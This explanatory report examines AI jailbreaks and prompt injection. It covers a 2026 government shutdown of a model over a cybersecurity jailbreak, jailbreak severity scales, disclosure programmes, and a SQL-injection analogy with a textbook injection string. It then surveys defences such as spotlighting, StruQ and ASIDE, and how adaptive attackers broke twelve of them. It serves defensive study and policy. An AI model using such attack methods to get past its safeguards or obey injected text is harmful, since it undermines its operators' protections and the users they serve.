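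A different report led to the shutdown. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials. An Anthropic source told Axios that on Friday afternoon the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat.

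That evening the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which requires a company to get a licence before it exports a named product. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The letter applied even to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

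The two sides disagree about what happened on the calls before the letter. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Nolan also relays a report that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak. The evidence for this is unclear, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

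They also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Officials considered it a national security threat because it gave access to abilities that Anthropic had meant to reserve for selected users of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

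Anthropic later reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had left out. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

If that comparison is right, an attacker would have gained very little from the jailbreak. But Anthropic's own policy is to block the automatic generation of exploits, so its safeguards had failed. Officials seem to have been reacting to that failure, while Anthropic was pointing to how little an attacker would gain, and both could be right. Much of the public evidence on severity comes from Anthropic, which ran the comparison and gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who found the government's response out of proportion.

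The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the government thought highly of safeguards that another part had considered weak enough to justify a shutdown.

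### Scoring a jailbreak

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published a draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

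- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches the work of experts or greatly speeds them up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
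- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret, scores 0.

Adding these scores makes sense if each extra point stands for a multiplication of the risk. Suppose that risk is roughly the product of four quantities, *g* for gain, *b* for breadth, *e* for ease and *d* for discoverability. Then

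log(risk) = log *g* + log *b* + log *e* + log *d*.

Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit but doesn't give this formula. The formula would explain why Anthropic stops scoring when capability gain is 0 and records the finding as CJS-0. If the attacker gains nothing, the product is zero however well the technique works, and no sum of ordinary scores can express that.

For other findings, the total sets a minimum level, which an assessor can raise but not lower. For example, a narrow and unreliable technique might deserve a higher level if it uncovered a critical new flaw in software that millions of people use. An assessor could also raise the level when no fix is likely soon. This limits a company's ability to play down a bad result, though it can still score the axes leniently.

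Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. If a jailbreak got a model to do the same today, it would score CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would probably also start at CJS-0. Google applies a similar principle when it refuses to pay for things that people can do with other tools. This is reasonable, since blocking an answer that is freely available elsewhere protects hardly anyone. But it means the score for one company's jailbreak depends on what other companies release. If a competitor released an equally strong model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would get lower severity scores even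 though the overall danger had increased.

A jailbreak's score also depends on how long the testers worked on it. The UK team's jailbreak would have looked much less serious on the first afternoon than it did two days later. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, partly addresses this problem by scoring how long a task the jailbreak can sustain. Otherwise, its four axes measure similar things to Anthropic's.

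| What the assessor judges | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| What harm becomes newly possible | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or tasks it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long task with tools | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
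| How many people could get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

CNAS would have the government assess reported jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each one, try variants of it on other companies' models and decide when it was safe to tell the public. Depending on the result, the response could range from a simple patch to identity checks to cutting off public access. CNAS also suggests that the government could strengthen the systems attackers would probably target, which would help even if the developer couldn't fix the jailbreak. If this process had existed in June, officials could have compared Fable 5 with other models before the shutdown, whereas Anthropic published its comparison afterwards.

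In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by what they let people do (capability gain), how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy, and that it resembles CVSS, the standard way of scoring software flaws from 0 to 10. The basic CVSS score describes features of a flaw that don't change over time, but a score that includes capability gain goes out of date whenever someone releases a better tool.

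None of Anthropic's axes measures how many companies' models a technique works on, although this matters a great deal in deciding who needs to know about a jailbreak. 0din.ai's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, another system inspired by CVSS, does compare techniques across models as well as topics.

### Who should receive the report

Someone who discovers a dangerous jailbreak may have nowhere safe to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting one. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including a redacted answer with clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

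For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to apply to a bounty programme and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. A researcher who won't sign can stay silent or publish the technique, which also gives it to attackers.

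Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that companies grade the reports themselves, often by criteria the researcher can't see. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to play down a jailbreak. It may also prefer not to acknowledge a report, since a written record of the risk could later help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better programmes, but they quote the companies' own terms, so readers can check the complaint about secrecy.

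Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. It pays nothing and covers only one model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the openness came from pressure after the shutdown rather than from a difference in risk. That may be part of the reason, but a better reason for extra secrecy about weapons is that nobody can take back instructions for making a nerve agent, whereas a software company can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model has exposed.

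Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, and to tell governments and other affected companies. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would check who was submitting a report, grade it against a common standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant authorities at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish, and it would release statistics on how long each company took.

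Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the forum's member companies already have a private arrangement, agreed in March 2025, to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. A clearinghouse would let outsiders contribute, but it would also hold working jailbreaks for many of the strongest models in one place, so it would need very good security.

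### Whether anyone can patch a tendency

Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, which is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. An ordinary software bug is often a mistake in a few lines of code, and once a programmer corrects those lines, the attack stops working on every updated copy. A jailbreak instead exploits a boundary that a model or classifier has learned from examples. CNAS favours a reporting process but accepts that no model learns this boundary perfectly and that some way across it will always remain.

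Paying for reports and fixing them one at a time achieves little if a model has hundreds of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. Suppose a model has 500 jailbreaks that are equally easy to find, and the company pays for reports of ten and fixes them. An attacker who finds one of the 500 at random still has a 98% chance of finding one that works.

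Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If each of the ten reports led to a fix that covered 30 different jailbreaks, 200 of the 500 would still work. The chance that a jailbreak the attacker found would work would fall to 40%, so they would need to find two or three on average. The model still wouldn't be safe, but each failed attempt would give the developer another chance to notice the attack. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks and respond to them.

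Whether reporting is worthwhile therefore depends on how well each fix also blocks variations of the reported jailbreak. For Fable 5, Anthropic has published a success rate only for the technique in Amazon's report. A more useful test would be to give the repaired system to people who know the general idea behind the jailbreak and count how many new versions they can get through.

The repair also increased false alarms. Software patches can cause problems too, but they don't usually work by blocking legitimate users. If each new jailbreak leads to a slightly stricter classifier, many repairs together could make the product much less useful. A company may therefore do better to leave some minor jailbreaks unfixed, and it needs a credible severity score to justify that decision to a government.

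## What the history of web injection attacks teaches, and where the comparison fails

Web developers first fought injection attacks much as AI companies now patch jailbreaks, by blocking each new attack as it appeared. Later they found ways to remove whole classes of flaw. Narisetty and colleagues sum up the lesson as "detection lost and structure won". The history supports their view of which methods worked, but the old flaws are still common, and the best of those methods relies on something a language model doesn't have.

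### SQL injection

Most websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's site finds a customer's orders by joining whatever name the visitor types to a fixed piece of SQL:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
database.run(query)
```

A visitor who types Ann sees Ann's orders. But a visitor can also type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and follow it with SQL of their own. In the usual textbook example, the database receives this:

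```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ann' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true of every row, and the site shows the visitor everybody's orders.

Many developers began with keyword filters, which reject any input containing words such as SELECT, UNION or DROP. These filters block a customer who mentions a credit union, and they miss the attack above, which uses none of those words. Escaping works better because the software doubles each quotation mark or puts a backslash in front of it, so the database reads the mark as part of the name. This also lets a customer called O'Brien use the site. But programmers have to remember to escape input everywhere, and escaping doesn't help where the query expects a number, because the attacker has no quotation marks to close.

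A web application firewall sits in front of the site and compares each request with patterns typical of attacks. Like Meta's LlamaFirewall, it can be added without changing the application, which helps when a flaw becomes public and the repair will take a week. But it checks the request without access to the query that the application will build from it, so it can't reliably predict what the text will do. As a result, it blocks some harmless requests and lets some attacks through.

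Perl, the language behind many early websites, has a taint mode that marks everything that comes from outside the program, such as form input and the contents of files, along with any value computed from it. If the program tries to use a marked value in a command to the operating system, Perl stops it. FIDES applies much the same idea to AI agents. But programmers normally had to switch taint mode on, and it didn't cover database queries unless they also set an option in the database library. They could clear the mark by matching a value against a pattern. Perl's designers meant this to force a check, but even a pattern that accepts anything clears the mark.

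The method that worked best was the parameterised query, also called a prepared statement:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
database.run(query, [name])
```

The database analyses the query before it receives the customer's name. It determines that the query returns one customer's orders and that the question mark is a placeholder for the name. Then it fills in the name, which it compares with the names in the table and never analyses as SQL. If a visitor types the textbook attack, the database looks for a customer literally named `Ann' OR '1'='1` and finds none. This process doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it works equally well against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

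The question mark in a parameterized query can stand only for a value. If a site lets visitors choose which column to sort by, the column's name has to go into the query itself, so the programmer needs to check it against a fixed list of permitted columns. A carelessly written query elsewhere in the program is still open to attack.

### Cross-site scripting

In cross-site scripting, or XSS, the attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser. A site that shows readers' comments might build its pages like this:

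```
page = "<p>" + comment + "</p>"
```

If a comment contains a script tag, which tells a browser to run what follows, every reader's browser runs the commenter's program with that reader's access to the site. Output encoding prevents this by replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML, the language of web pages, with codes that the browser displays but doesn't act on:

```
page = "<p>" + encode(comment) + "</p>"
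```

The browser now receives `&lt;script&gt;` where the comment had `<script>`, so readers see the tag as text and nothing runs. The right encoding depends on where the text goes, because paragraphs, links and program code each have different special characters. Many modern web frameworks therefore choose the encoding automatically.

Parameterised queries don't help here. A site could use one to store a malicious comment safely and unchanged, then serve it to browsers that run it, so each system that interprets the text needs its own boundary.

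Browser makers also tried to detect these attacks. Google's Chrome had a filter called XSS Auditor, which looked for scripts in a page that also appeared in the request for that page. Google removed it in 2019 because researchers kept finding ways past it and it sometimes broke harmless pages.

Content Security Policy (CSP) applies the security framing to web pages, as a second line of defence for when encoding fails. The site sends the browser a list of allowed script sources, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else. It also blocks scripts written directly into the page unless the policy allows them.

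Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, tested how well CSP worked in practice. They searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages, found 26,011 distinct policies, and automatically checked each for known weaknesses. An attacker could easily bypass 94.72% of the policies. The policies gave no protection against XSS on 99.34% of the hosts (roughly, individual websites) that had one.

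The most common cause was a setting called `unsafe-inline`, which allows scripts written directly into the page, including any that an attacker injects. It appeared without the safeguard that makes it safe in 87.63% of the policies intended to stop XSS. Weichselbaum and colleagues suspect that many sites needed the setting because they hadn't yet rewritten old pages that depended on such scripts.

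The researchers could still bypass 51.05% of the 2,437 policies without such an obvious mistake, mostly because a permitted site hosted something that an attacker could use to run their own script. Fourteen of the 15 sites that appeared most often on the lists had this problem. The median policy permitted 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of the policies of that length.

They recommended replacing the lists with nonces. A nonce is a random value, used once, that the site puts both in its policy and on each of its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts that carry the value, and an attacker who can insert text into the page can't guess it. At the time, fewer than 1% of policies used nonces.

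These results should worry people who favour the security framing, because nearly every real CSP policy was useless even though CSP didn't depend on recognising attacks. An AI agent's list of approved websites, such as the one developers can set for Codex, could fail in the same way if an approved site forwards requests elsewhere or lets strangers post on it. The nonce works better because it gives permission to a particular script rather than to everything at an address, and CaMeL's labels on individual values have a similar advantage.

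Trusted Types, which Google added to Chrome in 2020, guards against XSS caused when a site's own scripts insert a visitor's text into the page. When a site turns it on, the browser functions that can turn text into running code no longer accept ordinary text, only values of a special type that the developer creates in a few designated functions. A reviewer can then concentrate on those functions instead of searching the whole site for mistakes. As with Perl's patterns, a function that approves everything provides no protection.

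### Did structure win?

SQL injection ranks second, up from third, in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), an annual list from the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue. XSS ranks first. SQL injection ranked sixth in the 2019 edition, according to Security Magazine. These rankings contrast with David C's claim that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and that websites now rarely suffer from it.

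The rankings differ partly because they count different things.

| List | What it measures | SQL injection | XSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's Top 25 | Flaws in the CVE catalogue, weighted by severity | 2nd | 1st |
| MITRE's list of exploited weaknesses | Flaws that attackers have used, weighted by severity | Not in the top ten | 10th |
| OWASP's 2025 list | Mainly how many tested applications have each flaw, and how serious it is | "Low frequency/high impact" | "High frequency/low impact" |

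The catalogue mostly covers products that other people install, such as business software and website plugins. A flaw in a site that a company built for itself usually gets no entry. Thousands of flaws in obscure plugins can therefore push SQL injection up MITRE's list even if large, well-maintained sites have hardly any such flaws. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), SQL injection entries grew by almost 1,000 in a year and XSS entries by over 3,000. Some of that growth may come from better record-keeping, since publishers supplied a root cause for 67% of these entries, up from 53% a year earlier. MITRE also changed its counting method.

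Results from tests of actual applications are closer to David C's account. eWEEK's *OWASP Lists Top 10 Most Critical Web Application Risks* (2013) reported that OWASP ranked injection as the top risk that year. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on data from 2.8 million applications, ranked it fifth.

Attackers also seem to exploit SQL injection less than its rank in the Top 25 would suggest. MITRE counted four exploited SQL injection flaws, against 20 for a related weakness in which input becomes part of an operating system command. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* suggests several possible reasons, including that code-scanning tools find some flaws easily and that attackers prefer flaws that let them run their own code. It also warns that some kinds of attack are hard to detect, so the count may be incomplete.

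SQL injection can do a lot of damage even when it is rare. In 2023 criminals used it in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. The following year, according to ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it's time to delete SQL injection flaws for good*, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told developers to use parameterised queries. That remedy was already decades old, yet DC3's *VDP BugBytes* (2025), a bulletin from the US Defense Department's programme for reporting flaws, described researchers finding several places where databases accepted unfiltered input.

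CISA thinks the reason is organisational. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) describes the agency's August 2026 review of two years of flaws. In CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, 41.5% of entries belonged to types that had been in MITRE's Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have met MITRE's 2007 definition of an "unforgivable" flaw, which is one where the underlying mistake is well documented and easy to exploit. CISA wants software makers to eliminate whole classes of flaw during development, because defenders can't keep patching flaws one at a time.

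Narisetty and colleagues are right about what fixed SQL injection, but a structural fix removes a flaw only where developers use it. David C credits the decline in SQL injection partly to better defaults, which protect even programmers who never think about the problem. This dependence on adoption is discouraging for CaMeL and somewhat encouraging for Progent, which is easier to add to an existing agent. David C worries that companies are building AI into most of their applications before dealing with prompt injection, as they did with SQL injection, and that a similar wave of breaches could follow.

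### Why a prompt is not a query

SQL injection could be fixed because SQL has a grammar. A database can distinguish the commands in a query from the values, and it processes them entirely differently. The parameterised query relies on this existing distinction. David C points out that the same is true of other flaws of this type. For example, some processors can tag areas of memory with their purpose and enforce the separation in hardware.

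A language model does not distinguish instructions from data, because it predicts the next token from a developer's rule and a stranger's email in the same way. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to fully prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection. David C also considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect an equivalent fix.

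Escaping doesn't transfer well either. Developers often build prompts from templates, as they do web pages, and some use the same tools for both. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), a paper on one such tool, describes the boundary in the resulting prompt as "purely textual". Encoding HTML characters might spoil a fake role tag made with angle brackets, but an instruction in plain English has no special characters to encode. Software can also prevent outside text from containing the model's real role tags, but Ye and colleagues found that text in the right style could pass for a privileged role without those tags.

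The two systems also have to do different things with data. A database can store O'Brien's name without understanding it, but a model that summarises an email has to understand the email. If the email asks the reader to move a meeting to Friday, the model must recognise that as a request to summarise it well. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, point out that injections can happen by accident, when a model acts on instructions that someone wrote for a human reader. No attacker is involved, and the text would look harmless to any detector.

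### Marking the data

Researchers have nevertheless tried to give models a boundary of this kind. The simplest way is to mark the data and tell the model what the mark means. Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, call this spotlighting, and they tested three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** puts a marker throughout the text, for example in place of every space.
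- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a code that a capable model can read, such as base64.

The test used 1,000 documents, each written to make the model abandon its task and answer with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate, which was about 60% without them. Datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1% for summarising a document and to 8.0% for answering questions about one. Encoding reduced the two rates to 0.0% and 1.8%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo then made many more mistakes in its ordinary work. GPT-4 could read the encoded text without this problem.

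Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters, because an attacker who learns the marker can write it too. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for each request. If the software picks *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*ᵏ chance of guessing the marker, which for five characters from a set of 30 is about 1 in 24 million. The marker works like a nonce in CSP, except that a browser blocks any script without the right nonce, while a model only becomes less likely to follow text that carries the marker.

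It isn't even clear that models use the markers as a boundary. Hines and colleagues say they don't fully understand why spotlighting helps. Google researchers tested a version that inserted a marker every eight characters and concluded that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger injections (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). If so, the model may just have trouble recognising the attack as an instruction.

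### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train the model to respect the boundary. OpenAI's 2024 instruction hierarchy, which most chatbots now use in some form, ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above outside text. The model trains on conversations in which lower-ranked text conflicts with higher-ranked text, and is rewarded for following the higher-ranked text. This helps, but Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in which existing attacks that had not been adapted to the model had success scores of 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two benchmarks.

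StruQ, also from 2024, imitates the parameterised query more directly. The application sends the instruction and the data separately, and StruQ's software deletes anything in the data that resembles one of its reserved markers, then uses those markers to join the two. The developer also trains the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. Its successor, SecAlign, shows the model two answers to each such example, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injection, and trains it to prefer the first. StruQ and SecAlign both reported near-zero attack success on fixed tests, but both failed against attackers who adapted to them.

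These methods still send the labels and the data through the same channel. Hines and colleagues compare this to old telephone networks, which carried their control tones on the same line as the caller's voice. People imitated the tones to make free long-distance calls, and the networks eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like a similar separation for language models, but saw no straightforward way to build it into the models of 2024.

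Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, came close to doing so. Before a model processes a token, it converts it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. Normally a word has the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email. In ASIDE, the software knows where each token came from and rotates the embeddings of data by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers two at a time and changes each pair

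(*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*).

The rotation gives every data token a different form from the same token in an instruction, but its meaning can still be recovered. Because the software applies the rotation based on where the text came from, nothing an attacker writes can turn data into instructions. The model still has to learn what the rotation means, so Zverev and colleagues trained it on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, none containing an attack.

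### How well models separate the two

To test whether this worked, they used a measure from an earlier study by Zverev and other researchers. The test has 9,160 pairs of an instruction and some data. For each pair, the tester adds a small unrelated command, called a probe, first to the instruction and then to the data, and checks each time whether the model carries it out. A model that keeps the two apart should obey the probe in the instruction and ignore it in the data. The separation score is

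probes obeyed in the instruction but not in the data / probes obeyed in the instruction.

If a model obeys 900 probes when they are in the instruction and still obeys 600 of them when they are in the data, its score is 300/900, or 33%. Because the score counts only probes the model obeyed in the instruction, a model can't score well by ignoring everything. The probes are harmless, so the score measures confusion about roles rather than reluctance to do something dangerous.

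The earlier study found that none of the models it tested reliably separated instructions from data, and that neither prompting nor ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) solved the problem. ASIDE improved the score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with the same model trained with marker tokens and an explanatory prompt. Models trained with ASIDE answered ordinary requests about as well. An alternative called ISE, which adds a learned list of numbers to each data embedding instead of rotating it as ASIDE does, gave no consistent improvement.

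ASIDE also made the models harder to attack, though their training data contained no attacks. The figures below are averages across the models.

| Test of indirect injection | Attack success with markers and a prompt | Attack success with ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, coding tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ's tests, attacks of the kind StruQ trains on | 45.6% | 28.1% |
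| StruQ's tests, other attacks | 45% | 36% |

The experiment used a fixed set of attacks and small models, with at most 13 billion parameters, so a large model with ASIDE and training against attacks would presumably do better. But the labels were always correct and no attacker could forge them, and the models still followed some injected instructions. A model can therefore have accurate information about which text is data and still follow instructions in that text, so better labels alone won't fix the problem.

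### What would count as a prepared statement for prompts

*LLMON* (2026) proposes a markup language for prompts because ordinary chat templates don't reliably separate instructions from data. A standard notation would be useful, but with a parameterised query, the database also guarantees that no value can change the query.

We can state the equivalent for an AI agent. Let *u* be the user's request, *d* the outside text that the agent reads, and *P*(*u*, *d*) the plan that it follows. The guarantee would be that

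*P*(*u*, *d*) = *P*(*u*, *d*′)

for every pair of texts *d* and *d*′, including texts that an attacker wrote with full knowledge of the system. Spotlighting, StruQ, SecAlign and ASIDE only make it less likely that an injected text will change the plan.

CaMeL does meet this condition, because its privileged model writes the program before anything reads the outside text. The program is like the query with its question mark, and the email is like the name. So a kind of prepared statement for prompts already exists, but in the system around the model rather than in the model itself.

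It also guarantees less than the original. A database compares O'Brien's name with other names, and no name can make that comparison go wrong. But CaMeL's quarantined model has to interpret the email, so an attacker can still change what the model returns.

Some requests, such as the request to do the tasks in Alice's to-do email, can't be carried out with a fixed plan. A company has the same problem when it lets its analysts write their own SQL. Parameterised queries can't help there, so the company restricts the analysts' accounts to reading certain tables.

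A jailbreak leaves nothing to separate, because the forbidden request is itself the user's instruction.

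## How detectors and trained models fare against attackers who adapt

When nothing in a system separates a malicious instruction from a legitimate one, the developer has to rely on a model or detector to recognise the malicious one. These defences often look excellent on the fixed sets of attacks that developers usually test them on, but they do much worse against people trying to beat them.

### Why fixed tests are too easy

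A fixed test consists of attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers often train a new defence on similar examples, so a low attack success rate may only show that the defence has learned to recognise such attacks. An attacker whose old attacks fail will write a different one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that fixed tests therefore give a false sense of security. They add that defences with near-zero published attack success rates are often among the easiest to break.

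Scores on fixed tests also go out of date. Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI systems, collects the best indirect injections from those contests into a benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 report on that model's safety tests, gives a figure of 4.8% for Opus 5 on a version of the benchmark with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

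Anthropic leaves out models that contestants recently targeted, because attacks written for one model tend to work best on that model. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published scores only describe models before contestants have written attacks for them.

Fixed tests remain popular because they are cheap to run and make models easy to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that includes another fixed test, which measures whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis calls it a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated ones.

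### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences of four kinds. Prompting defences add text to the model's input, training defences change the model, filters are separate detectors, and secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The researchers gave automated attackers plenty of computing power and let them revise each attempt after seeing how the defended system responded.

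In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers got very different results. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the outside text) let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, and Data Sentinel was reported to miss almost no attacks. Meta found that its larger Prompt Guard 2 model prevented 81.2% of attacks.

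| Kind of defence | Defence | Meant to stop | Attack success after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Injections | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Injections | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Injections | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Injections | 96% |
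| Filter | Protect AI | Injections | Over 90% |
| Filter | Prompt Guard | Injections | Over 90% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Injections | Over 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Injections | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Injections | Every case tested |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Injections | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The tests differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. PIGuard's 71% looks better than the rest, but it is still not good enough for a company to rely on.

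The filters failed partly because many of the successful injections contained neither obviously harmful content nor a clear attempt to override the user. Willison's request to forward the sales figures has the same property. A stricter filter could catch more of these, but it would also block more ordinary emails.

The training defences failed for a reason already known from image recognition, where researchers spent a decade trying to stop small changes to a picture from fooling a classifier. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't protect against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the model throughout training did help, but only against the types of attack used. Nasr and colleagues think the same is true of language models, so training may still help if developers do it this way.

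In a study by Jia and colleagues, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attacks on StruQ scored about 1.00 out of 1 on one benchmark and between 0.80 and 1.00 on another. SecAlign held up better, with attacks scoring 0.88 and 0.46. Jia and colleagues also tested Attention Tracker, a detector with a perfect AUC on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of the attacks on a different benchmark, and all of them after the attacker adapted.

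Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. For example, an attacker targeting a filter could see its confidence score after each attempt, which a thief emailing a stranger's AI assistant normally couldn't. They also say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors isn't secure the way good encryption is. That standard is reasonable for a guarantee, but a company may still want to know how much a successful attack would cost.

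### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part in 40 challenges based on AgentDojo tasks, and together they beat every challenge. The researchers also tested an automated attacker on a subset of the scenarios. It succeeded in 69% of them, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives automated testing may therefore still fail against people.

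However, most individual submissions failed. In one challenge, MELON reduced the share of submissions that succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Prompt Guard, compared with 9.3% without it. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. The contest rewarded short attacks, so people who had found one that worked kept submitting shorter versions, which can raise or lower the success rate for reasons unrelated to the defence. The contest is good evidence that somebody can beat each of these defences, but much weaker evidence of how often a typical attacker would.

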